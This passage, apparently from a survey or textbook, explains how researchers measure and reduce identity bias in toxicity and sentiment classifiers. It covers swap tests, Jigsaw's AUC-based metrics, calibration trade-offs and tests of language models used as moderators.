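A second classifier ignores identity terms, so swapping them never changes its decisions. But it classifies every comment about weddings correctly and every comment about mosques incorrectly, so it flags none of the benign comments about gay people and all of the benign comments about Muslims.

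An imperfect classifier can also meet both criteria, even when base rates differ. For example, a classifier might ignore identity terms and flag any comment containing a word from a list of insults. If those words appear in 70% of toxic comments and 2% of benign comments about each group, the classifier satisfies equalized odds as well as the swap test.

### What happened when Garg and colleagues reduced the swap gap

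Garg and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three ways of reducing the gap for a list of 50 identity terms:

- **Hiding the term** replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one.
- **Adding swapped copies** puts altered versions of the training comments into the training data, with their original labels.
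- **Penalising score differences** adds a cost to the quantity that training minimises. The cost is λ times the average difference between the raw scores of a comment and a swapped copy, so a larger λ means a stronger penalty.

They used 35 of the terms in training and held the rest back, to see whether the methods would work for words they had not covered. They then measured fairness on comments from a different forum. For the swap gap they used comments of at most ten words or so, because swaps in longer texts more often produce nonsense, and they looked mainly at benign comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. They also measured how much the true negative rate (the share of benign comments left alone) and the true positive rate differed between pairs of identity terms:

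| Method | Swap gap, trained terms | Swap gap, held-back terms | True negative gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Hiding the term | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Adding swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.05) | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

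The strong penalty almost eliminated the swap gap for the trained terms and halved the true negative gap, so the classifier wrongly flagged benign comments at more similar rates across groups. But the true positive gap grew by more than a third, so protection from abuse became less equal. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with every method ranking a toxic comment above a benign one about 96% of the time.

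None of the methods helped much with the held-back terms. Hiding the term could even create new differences. With the term hidden, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both, while the same sentence with "Christian", a held-back term, scored 0.16. With the strong penalty, all three sentences scored at or near 0.14.

To find out why the true positive gap had grown, the researchers looked at toxic comments on which the ordinary classifier and the strongly penalised one disagreed. The penalised classifier missed 83 that the ordinary one caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. Only one researcher judged which comments had asymmetric swaps, finding them in 27 of the 83 and none of the 20. A classifier trained to disregard identity terms would be expected to miss such comments, because it cannot recognise abuse that depends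 on those terms. But they make up only about a third of the new misses.

Applying the penalty only to benign comments, with λ = 1, still reduced the swap gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029. The penalty had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, so the classifier could no longer distinguish them in toxic comments either.

### Choosing better swaps

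Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to leave out asymmetric pairs automatically. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each sentence was, and applied the penalty only to swaps at least as probable as the original. GPT-2 would presumably assign a lower probability to a sentence about terrorism with "Christian" than with "Muslim", so the method would not require equal scores for that pair. The method therefore relies on GPT-2's stereotypes to determine when groups should be treated alike. When three of the researchers chose between two possible swaps, they agreed with the model 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

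On posts from the social network Gab, their classifier detected hate speech as well as an ordinary classifier and better than one trained with a version of Garg and colleagues' penalty. The swap gap in raw scores, which can exceed 1, fell from 1.99 to 0.87 on template sentences where the group should not matter, and from 2.22 to 0.75 on stereotypical sentences. The researchers count the second drop as an improvement, but their method was meant to let scores differ on stereotypical sentences.

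Training on swapped copies can also widen the swap gap for some sentences. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) generated copies in four ways and tested the resulting classifiers on short Dutch templates. On benign templates such as "hug [group]", the gap fell from 0.36 to about 0.01 or less. On toxic ones such as "destroy [group]", it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32, although these sentences are hostile whichever group they name. The average gap still fell, from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16. All four methods also reduced the differences between groups in flagging rates and error rates. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the rise on toxic templates came from unrealistic copies, such as one that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young".

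### Two measures that disagree about who is disfavoured

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) compared the two kinds of measure in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*. A group measure compares real texts about women with real texts about men, while a swap measure compares each text with a copy in which the gendered words have been changed.

Their first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography with the job title removed, using nearly 400,000 biographies. A simple classifier based on word counts recognised female physicians 10.5 percentage points more often than male ones. But changing the gendered words in the same biographies from male to female made it recognise physicians 0.5 points less often. The researchers then made the classifier ignore all explicitly gendered words. Swapping these words then made no difference to its recognition rates,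 but most of the gaps between women and men remained, because other words in their biographies also differed.

The second task was to detect toxicity in 58,602 comments from Civil Comments that mentioned women or men. The researchers tried adding swapped copies, and also reweighting, which gives training comments more or less influence so that neither gender is associated with toxicity. In this table, a positive number means that the classifier flagged comments about women more often:

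| Training | Real comments, women minus men | Swapped comments, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Swapped copies | −3.0 points | +0.3 points |
| Reweighting | −1.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Both | −1.8 points | +0.3 points |

The ordinary classifier was harsher on comments about men by the group measure, but harsher on comments about women by the swap measure. Each remedy improved the measure it was designed for and made the other worse, while using both remedies together improved both measures.

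Base rates explain much of the first column. In the training data, 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men were toxic, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about −2 points. But the measures also disagreed when Chen and colleagues looked only at toxic comments, where base rates have no effect. Among real toxic comments, the ordinary classifier caught 2.8 points fewer of those about women than of those about men. When each toxic comment was tested in a female and a male version, it caught 2.3 points more of the female versions.

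Unlike the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, this one is an empirical finding and not a theorem. Reducing the swap gap does not always increase the differences between groups. On the biographies, reweighting improved both kinds of measure, and Garg and colleagues' weak penalty slightly improved all four of their measures. A better method might remove the conflict, except where the swap changes the correct label.

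### Is identity a word one can swap?

Changing one word often leaves other signs of the group behind. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church. Replacing only "Christ" with "Vishnu" puts a Hindu god in a Christian building. Lohia therefore changes several words together, so that "She is going to church" also becomes "He is going to temple". Even this would not change the writer's dialect, which can affect scores even when the text contains no identity term.

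A deeper objection is that a person's identity cannot be changed separately from the rest of them. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that social relations and meanings make up categories such as sex and race, and are not merely their effects. If being a woman partly consists of being treated and judged in certain ways, it is unclear who the "same person" would be as a man. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) adds that one must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

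*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes a different kind of comparison, using "backtracking" counterfactuals to work out what earlier circumstances would have had to differ for someone to belong to another group. This avoids assuming that identity can change in isolation.

Garg and colleagues have a simpler answer, which is to change words rather than people. Anyone can change a word, so the test is well defined. A swap gap of zero shows that the score does not depend on the listed words, but the classifier may still treat the people those words name unfairly, because the same words can mean different things when said of different groups.

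### Newer evidence from language models

Large language models still fail swap tests, though less crudely than the classifier that scored "Some people are gay" 0.98. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on 421 templates from HateCheck, a published test for hate speech detectors, filling each template with seven groups in turn. All four were at least 95% accurate on the full test, averaged over hateful and non-hateful sentences. But two of them, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively.

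Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations followed this pattern in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hatred of women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but Hy4's decisions did differ between the groups. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the difference. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hatred of immigrants when the definition was included.

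Some of these pairs may be asymmetric. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A reader could therefore take a threat against "that woman" as personal and the same threat against "that trans person" as hatred of a group. Wang and Song follow HateCheck, which labels both hateful.

Swapping the group names also showed that one apparent bias came largely from the test set. A third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of the wrong flags were on sentences containing slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups.

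Who is speaking can matter as well as who is mentioned. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept jokes the same and swapped the identities of the teller and the listener. The swaps consistently changed which jokes leading models refused to produce, what intentions they attributed to the teller and how much harm they predicted. Some of these differences may be fair, because a joke about a group can mean something different when a member of that group tells it.

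*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on identical treatment. The team found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests rewarded language models for treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. Some are factual, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Others ask which of two statements is more harmful, on the view that calling a Muslim a terrorist does more harm than saying it of someone whose group does not face that stereotype.

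Models that did almost perfectly on two popular fairness tests rarely scored above 75% on these questions. Telling three of the larger models to avoid bias made them worse in nearly every case at recognising differences between groups. Some changed correct factual answers to wrong ones, such as that neither men nor women were overrepresented in an occupation where women were. Those answers are wrong whatever one's moral views, whereas the questions about harm depend on a moral view that not everyone shares, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences also led them to distinguish between groups where they should not have.

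## How toxicity researchers measure bias, and what improving one measure does to the others

Most of the measures toxicity researchers use come from the team at Jigsaw that built Perspective. The work began when Dixon and colleagues traced their early model's bias against the word "gay" to its training data, where the word was six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. They checked 51 identity terms for the same imbalance and found that "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "homosexual" four times, while "atheist" and "feminist" were about equally common in both.

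### Counting errors term by term

A random sample of comments reveals little about this problem, because few of them contain any particular term. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", which is benign, and "I hate all [identity]", which is toxic. Filling them with about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The researchers then added up how far each term's error rate lay from the overall rate:

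false positive difference = sum over terms of |overall false positive rate − term's false positive rate|

Suppose three terms appear in equal numbers of benign sentences, and the classifier wrongly flags 25%, 4% and 1% of them. The overall rate is 10%, so the three terms differ from it by 15, 6 and 9 percentage points, which add up to 30. A second sum uses false negative rates in the same way, and a classifier that satisfies equalized odds scores zero on both.

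To reduce the bias, Dixon and colleagues added benign text containing the most skewed terms until comments with each term were toxic about as often as comments overall. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. Labelling more comments would have been expensive, so they took the text from Wikipedia articles and assumed it was benign. They checked 1,000 of these texts and found that 99.5% were benign. They added 4,620 texts to the 127,820 training comments. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen pieces of Wikipedia articles, to test whether any extra text would help.

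| | Original data | Random text added | Benign identity text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

These totals depend on the number of terms counted, so they are useful only for comparing models. The targeted text cut the false positive difference by 29%, but the random text did not reduce it. The false negative difference also fell, although the researchers had added no toxic examples.

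Every term appears in the same sentences, half of which are toxic, so the base rates in this test are equal and the impossibility theorems do not apply. The sentences are also meant to be unambiguous, so any gap between terms is a defect in the classifier.

### One number for every threshold

Both sums depend on the threshold, but websites choose different thresholds, and some use the scores only to sort comments for review. A common alternative is the AUC ("area under the ROC curve"), which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random benign one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dixon and colleagues' targeted text barely changed the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments, which was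 0.959 with the added text and 0.960 without it.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues imagined a classifier that scores comments about tall, average and short people, and gives much higher scores to all comments about short people, toxic or benign. Within each group the AUC is 0.93, because toxic comments usually outscore benign ones. But many benign comments about short people outscore toxic comments about the other groups, so the AUC across all comments is only 0.79.

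Their solution was pinned AUC, which is the AUC calculated on a mix of the comments about a group and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. It was 0.79 for short people and 0.84 for the other two groups, so it showed which group the classifier treated differently.

The team soon advised against using pinned AUC on real data. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective's first toxicity model on the templates, then randomly deleted half of the benign sentences containing "gay" and tested it again. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which made the model look less biased even though it was the same model.

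This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, since the toxic and benign comments in a pair can each come from either the group or the general sample. The bias shows up in the AUC that compares benign sentences about gay people with toxic sentences from the general sample. When half the sentences in each source are toxic, this AUC has a weight of 25%. After the deletion, two-thirds of the "gay" sentences were toxic, and the weight fell to 17%. With the base rates in Civil Comments, 28.4% for comments about gay people and 8% overall, it would be 10%. Pinned AUC would therefore tend not to detect wrongful flags for the groups that attract the most abuse.

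### Separate measures for separate errors

Borkan and colleagues proposed reporting the comparisons separately in the paper that introduced Civil Comments. They call the comments that do not mention the group under examination the background, and they define three AUCs:

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Benign comments from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier cannot tell toxic from benign comments about the group |
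| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Benign comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

Each measure takes all its toxic comments from one source and all its benign comments from one source, so the proportion of toxic comments in a group does not distort the result.

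Two further measures, the average equality gaps, compare comments that have the same label:

positive gap = 1/2 − P(toxic background comment outscores toxic comment about the group)

negative gap = 1/2 − P(benign background comment outscores benign comment about the group)

A gap of zero means that neither the group's comments nor background comments with the same label tend to score higher. At +0.5, the group's comments always score higher, and at −0.5 they always score lower. The classifier may produce false positives if the negative gap, which covers non-toxic comments, is well above zero, and it may miss abuse if the positive gap, which covers toxic comments, is well below zero.

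Suppose two benign background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.7 and 0.8. Two benign comments about the group score 0.5 and 0.75, and two toxic ones score 0.85 and 0.95. The subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1, but the BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the benign comment at 0.75 outscores the toxic one at 0.7. Both equality gaps are +0.5. If that benign comment scored 0.65 instead, the BPSN AUC would rise to 1, and a threshold of 0.68 would separate toxic from benign perfectly. The gaps would still be +0.5, since every comment about the group would still score higher than its background counterparts. The gaps can therefore detect a shift in scores that causes no mistakes at a well-chosen threshold, and Borkan and colleagues leave users to decide whether such a shift matters.

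All five measures can also miss a real problem. For example, a classifier might give every toxic background comment a score of 0.8, but give half the toxic comments about the group 0.6 and the other half 0.95. If benign comments have the same distribution of scores in both sets, all below 0.5, then all three AUCs are 1 and both gaps are zero. Yet a threshold of 0.7 misses half the toxic comments about the group and none of the toxic background comments. Borkan and colleagues prove that if true positive rates are equal at every threshold, the positive gap is zero. But a gap of zero guarantees only that the rates are equal at some threshold between the extremes where the classifier flags everything or nothing.

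None of the five measures calibration, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave them all unchanged.

*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) describes several such AUCs, including BNSP, that one could require a classifier to equalize between groups, and notes that many more are possible.

### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, for which Jigsaw had added benign text in the way that Dixon and colleagues proposed. On the template sentences, the results for four terms were:

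| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.35 | +0.41 |

In the first version, a benign sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic background sentence in more than half of pairs. In the sixth, this happened in 9% of pairs. BNSP AUC was already close to 1 for these terms and did not fall, so the improvement did not make the classifier worse at detecting abuse.

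However, the negative gap for "homosexual" hardly moved. At +0.45, a benign sentence with the word still outscored a benign background sentence 95% of the time. A website with a suitable threshold would have wrongly flagged far fewer comments than before, but one that sorted comments by score would still have ranked harmless sentences about gay people as more toxic than other harmless sentences.

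The classifier was more biased on real comments than on the templates, and it improved less on them. Among comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text, the sixth version was less biased than the first for most groups. It did not improve for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no benign text. When comments of all lengths were measured together, bias changed little. Borkan and colleagues suggest that the remedy may not have carried over to longer comments, though the first version was already less biased on those.

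Researchers will be unable to repeat such tests once Perspective closes, and Jigsaw will offer no direct help with moving to another system, according to the closure notice. The tests were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version of the service to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A published bias figure therefore describes the model only as it was when tested. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare groups within that archive, but they will not be able to score new sentences or swapped copies.

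### When better ranking brings worse calibration

Since the Jigsaw measures ignore calibration, a method can improve them and make calibration worse. Surana found this on Civil Comments. He took a sample of 200,000 comments, trained the small language model DistilBERT on 160,000 of them, and tested it on 20,000. He compared three ways of training it:

- Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comments.
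- Reweighting gives more influence to comments from rare combinations of group and label, such as toxic comments about Jewish people, up to a limit of 50 times the normal weight.
- Group DRO, short for "distributionally robust optimization", repeatedly increases the weight of the groups on which the classifier has the highest loss.

The table gives results for comments mentioning white people and two figures for other comments. The calibration gap is the expected calibration error for the group minus the error for the background.

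| | Ordinary | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Benign comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Calibration error, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |

Both alternatives raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups that Surana examined, and lowered BNSP AUC for all four groups where he could measure it. So benign comments about a group were less likely to outscore toxic background comments, but toxic comments about the group were more likely to score below benign background comments. Subgroup AUC did not change, so the alternatives had shifted each group's scores relative to the background without getting better at distinguishing toxic from benign comments within the group.

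Reweighting tripled the calibration gap for white people and widened it for the other seven groups. Some loss of calibration is to be expected. Liu and colleagues proved that a classifier tends towards calibration when it is trained to predict well on comments like those it will score, but reweighting trains it on an artificial mixture of comments.

Group DRO almost eliminated the calibration gap, but only because the scores became unreliable for everyone. Its calibration error on background comments was 0.118, about 12 times that of ordinary training. Surana reports an even higher error, 0.134, for the whole test set. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the groups' errors were close to the background's and the error on a combined set cannot exceed the average error of its parts. Both are far higher than the error from ordinary training.

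The Jigsaw measures also did not show a change among the highest scores. Reweighting improved BPSN AUC and lowered the average score of benign comments mentioning white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but it pushed a minority of those comments close to 1. The score of the sentence "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", which raters had labelled benign, rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removed everything above 0.9 would wrongly remove one in ten benign comments mentioning white people, compared with one in 200 after ordinary training.

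Surana then tested a common safeguard, letting the classifier decide only the cases it is most confident about and leaving the rest to people. With ordinary training, the error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% when the classifier skipped the least confident 30% of comments. But for comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more no matter how many the classifier skipped, because it was confident in many of its mistakes. With Group DRO, skipping more comments raised the overall error rate. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy that adjusts the confidence of all scores by a single factor, did not help any of the three classifiers.

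These results rest on few comments. Of the 20,000 in the test set, 18,217 mentioned none of the eight groups. The number mentioning each group ranged from 83 for Jewish people to 566 for women, and was 276 for white people. Samples this small inflate calibration error. If the 276 comments mentioning white people were spread evenly over Surana's 15 score bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an error of about 0.07. Most comments score low, so the effect of chance is probably smaller, but it could explain a good part of the ordinary classifier's gap of 0.077. Chance is much less likely to explain the rise to 0.232, because all three classifiers scored the same comments and the 95% intervals for the two gaps (0.064 to 0.144 and 0.182 to 0.288) do not overlap.

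The findings may also be specific to this model and dataset. When Surana tested the ordinary classifier on social media posts from another dataset, HateXplain, its AUC dropped to 0.564, little better than guessing.

### Forced conflicts and removable defects

The impossibility theorems rule out certain combinations of criteria, but they do not prevent a classifier from meeting any single criterion. For example, they do not require a classifier to be badly calibrated for one group, or for every group, as Group DRO was. With enough labelled comments about each group, researchers could calibrate the scores for every group, but those scores could not also give every group equal error rates at every threshold.

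This makes the Jigsaw measures harder to interpret, because a classifier with correct probabilities can have a low BPSN AUC and a high BNSP AUC. Surana takes that pattern as the signature of a classifier that treats identity terms as signs of toxicity. The classifier in the earlier three-score example was perfectly calibrated for comments about gay people and about nurses. With comments about nurses as the background, its BPSN AUC for gay people is 0.60 and its BNSP AUC is 0.94. More of the comments about gay people are toxic in that example, so the classifier is right, given the information it has, to assign higher scores to benign ones with ambiguous wording.

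Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found a similar pattern in real data. They trained a score on the COMPAS records that was well calibrated for both Black and white defendants and ranked people about equally well within each group, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.70. Across groups, white defendants who did not reoffend were rated safer than Black defendants who committed a new violent offence in 81% of pairs, while Black defendants who did not reoffend were rated safer than white defendants who committed one in only 60%. A second training method that optimized ranking directly gave almost the same gap.

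One way to identify a defect is to test the classifier where base rates are equal and the right answer is clear, as the templates do. Another is to see whether the gap can shrink without anything else getting worse. Dixon and colleagues achieved this by adding text, which reduced both error differences and barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments.

Adragna and colleagues give a more extreme example, using the comments they had selected so that the link between group and toxicity reversed between training and testing. They tried invariant risk minimization, which trains on several collections of comments and favours patterns that hold in all of them. For comments about Black people, the average gap in error rates fell from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 48% to 58%. Both improved because the ordinary classifier had been relying on a link that no longer held. On comments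 like those in the training data, where the link did hold, the new method was less accurate than the ordinary classifier (81% compared with 85%). It had also learned to use the length of a comment, which is less objectionable than using the group but is unlikely to cause toxicity.

Surana's reweighting improved BPSN AUC but worsened BNSP AUC, calibration and overall AUC. The theorems describe a classifier that gives up calibration to obtain equal error rates, but they cannot account for all of the loss here, because the error rates did not become equal. The overall error rate for comments mentioning white people was 19.9 percentage points above the background's before reweighting and 21.7 points above it afterward. A better method might therefore avoid some of the loss.

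Researchers can find out how much of the conflict between two measures is avoidable in practice by searching for the best available compromises. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) does this for overall accuracy and the balance of accuracy between speakers of different English dialects. It looks for Pareto optimal classifiers, in which neither measure can improve unless the other gets worse. The limits found this way hold only for a particular type of model and dataset, whereas the impossibility theorems hold for every classifier.

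Removing one bias can create another. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) call this "bias shift" in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, and illustrate it with a method that replaces specific words with more general ones. Borkan and colleagues similarly warn against combining their five measures into one number, because a gain on one could hide a loss on another.

### Measuring language models used as moderators

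Calibration and ranking-based measures such as BPSN AUC require scores, which some language models now used for moderation do not provide. Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with a category of harm, and AllenAI's WildGuard answers yes or no. Researchers can still compare the error rates of such systems across groups, as Dixon and colleagues first did.

Accuracy still differs widely between groups. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) tested language models and other classifiers on toxic and benign texts about many groups, and found accuracy ranging from 41% to 100% depending on the group. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so these figures do not show whether the systems flagged harmless texts or missed abuse. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote 40% of the test texts, and the systems did about 20% better on those than on the rest. Borkan and colleagues had likewise found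 less bias on templates than on real comments. Tests built from artificial text may therefore make classifiers look better than they are.

A language model's stated confidence in its answer can be used as a score. Wang and Song collected this score from the four models they tested on hate speech templates. It separated correct answers from mistakes well for GLM-5.3-Flash, with an AUC of 0.925, but less well for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, at 0.778. MiniMax's stated confidence was at least 0.9 in 84% of its mistakes. The models' confidence in their mistakes also did not differ systematically between groups, so sending low-confidence cases to human moderators would not close the gap in how often the models miss hatred of women.

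Wang and Song also found 26 sentences that all four models got wrong, when about three would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse that did not target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage." The models labelled them hateful, but they are not hate speech under the test's definition. These mistakes come from a disagreement over what counts as hate speech, and would count as false positives in any of the measures above.

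In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four models built for moderation, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, for example to express pride. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Whether a system was designed for moderation made little difference. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt affected only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their explanations more than their decisions.

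Some of the disagreement may arise because Chance and Chang counted every "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgment that the slur was an insult. Something else in the post may have triggered some of those verdicts.

Tracking improvement over time is no easier with OpenAI's moderation model than it was with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers the model under a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and can change the model behind it. Without fixed versions, outsiders cannot compare older and newer models, as Borkan and colleagues did with Perspective's first and sixth.

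## Sentiment systems and the choice of a fairness test

A toxicity score usually leads to a decision about the comment itself, such as removing it. A sentiment score places a text on a scale from negative to positive, and no website deletes a restaurant review for scoring low. The harm comes later, when someone uses the scores. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), an overview of the field, lists uses in commerce, policy-making and health. A restaurant owner can lose customers if a site ranks restaurants by the sentiment of their reviews. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, give the example of a support line that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. Summaries can also mislead. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes AI summaries of product reviews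 that favour the positive ones and so leave out what unhappy customers wrote.

### Three instructions for the same reviews

The fairness criteria also apply to sentiment scales, with true sentiment replacing the toxic label. Separation compares texts with the same true sentiment, and calibration requires texts scored 0.7 to have an average true sentiment of 0.7 in every group. Demographic parity (the same distribution of scores for every group) and the swap test don't use labels, so they don't change.

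The criteria can pull a system in different directions. Take an invented review site that uses the text of a review to estimate the chance that the customer was satisfied. It has 1,000 reviews of Italian restaurants and 1,000 of Mexican ones:

| Wording | Italian | Of these, satisfied | Mexican | Of these, satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favourable | 600 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Mixed | 200 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
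| Clearly unfavourable | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 1,000 | 580 |

Suppose the mixed reviews differ only in the name of the cuisine, as in "Decent Mexican food, slow service". The most accurate score is 0.6 for those that mention Italian food and 0.4 for those that mention Mexican food. To pass the swap test, a system must give both kinds of review the same score, and the best shared score is 0.5.

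Demographic parity requires larger changes. The most accurate way to achieve it is to rank each cuisine's reviews from best to worst, breaking ties at random, and give the two reviews at each rank the average of their accurate scores. The scores of 100 clearly favourable Italian reviews then fall from 1 to 0.7, and those of 100 clearly unfavourable Mexican reviews rise from 0 to 0.3.

| Aim | Mixed reviews, Italian | Mixed reviews, Mexican | All reviews, Italian | All reviews, Mexican | Mean squared error |
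|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.048 |
| Passing the swap test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| Demographic parity | 0.4 on average | 0.6 on average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.067 |

Under demographic parity, a mixed review now tends to score higher if it mentions Mexican food, so the system fails the swap test in the opposite direction.

The right choice depends partly on what the site does with the scores. If it wants to know how satisfied each cuisine's customers are, it needs the accurate scores, because the swap-tested ones shrink a real gap of 14 points to 10. If it ranks individual restaurants, the accurate scores are harder to defend. They would place a Mexican restaurant below an Italian one with equivalent reviews because of what customers thought of other Mexican restaurants. Demographic parity makes most sense if the gap reflects customers' prejudice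 rather than the quality of their meals.

Real reviews give some reason to suspect prejudice. Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky (2023), in *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews*, studied 2.1 million Yelp reviews. Reviewers were more likely to describe Asian and Latin American restaurants as cheap or dirty than European ones, even among the most expensive restaurants and after the researchers controlled for price, average star rating and neighbourhood. The study's word lists also include favourable terms such as "affordable" and "clean", so not all of this difference would lower a sentiment score. But when a reviewer writes "dirty", replacing "Mexican" with "Italian" leaves that word in place, so a system can pass the swap test and still reproduce the reviewers' prejudice in its rankings.

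### Swapping names in 219 systems

Despite this limit, researchers have mostly tested sentiment systems with swaps, largely because the tester doesn't need labels and only has to believe that two sentences deserve the same score.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the first large test of this kind. They wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and filled them with 40 first names common among African Americans or European Americans, and pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son". They added the resulting 8,640 sentences to the test data of a 2018 competition in which systems scored tweets from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment or for the strength of an emotion. The 50 teams learned what the extra sentences were for only after submitting their results.

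The table shows how many of the 219 submissions gave consistently higher scores to one group, by a strict test of statistical significance:

| Quantity scored | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
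| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |

Most systems rated the same sentence as angrier, more fearful, sadder and less positive when it contained an African American name. The differences were usually small. Among systems with a consistent gender or race difference, the average difference was at most 0.03. However, changing one word could move a score by as much as 0.34.

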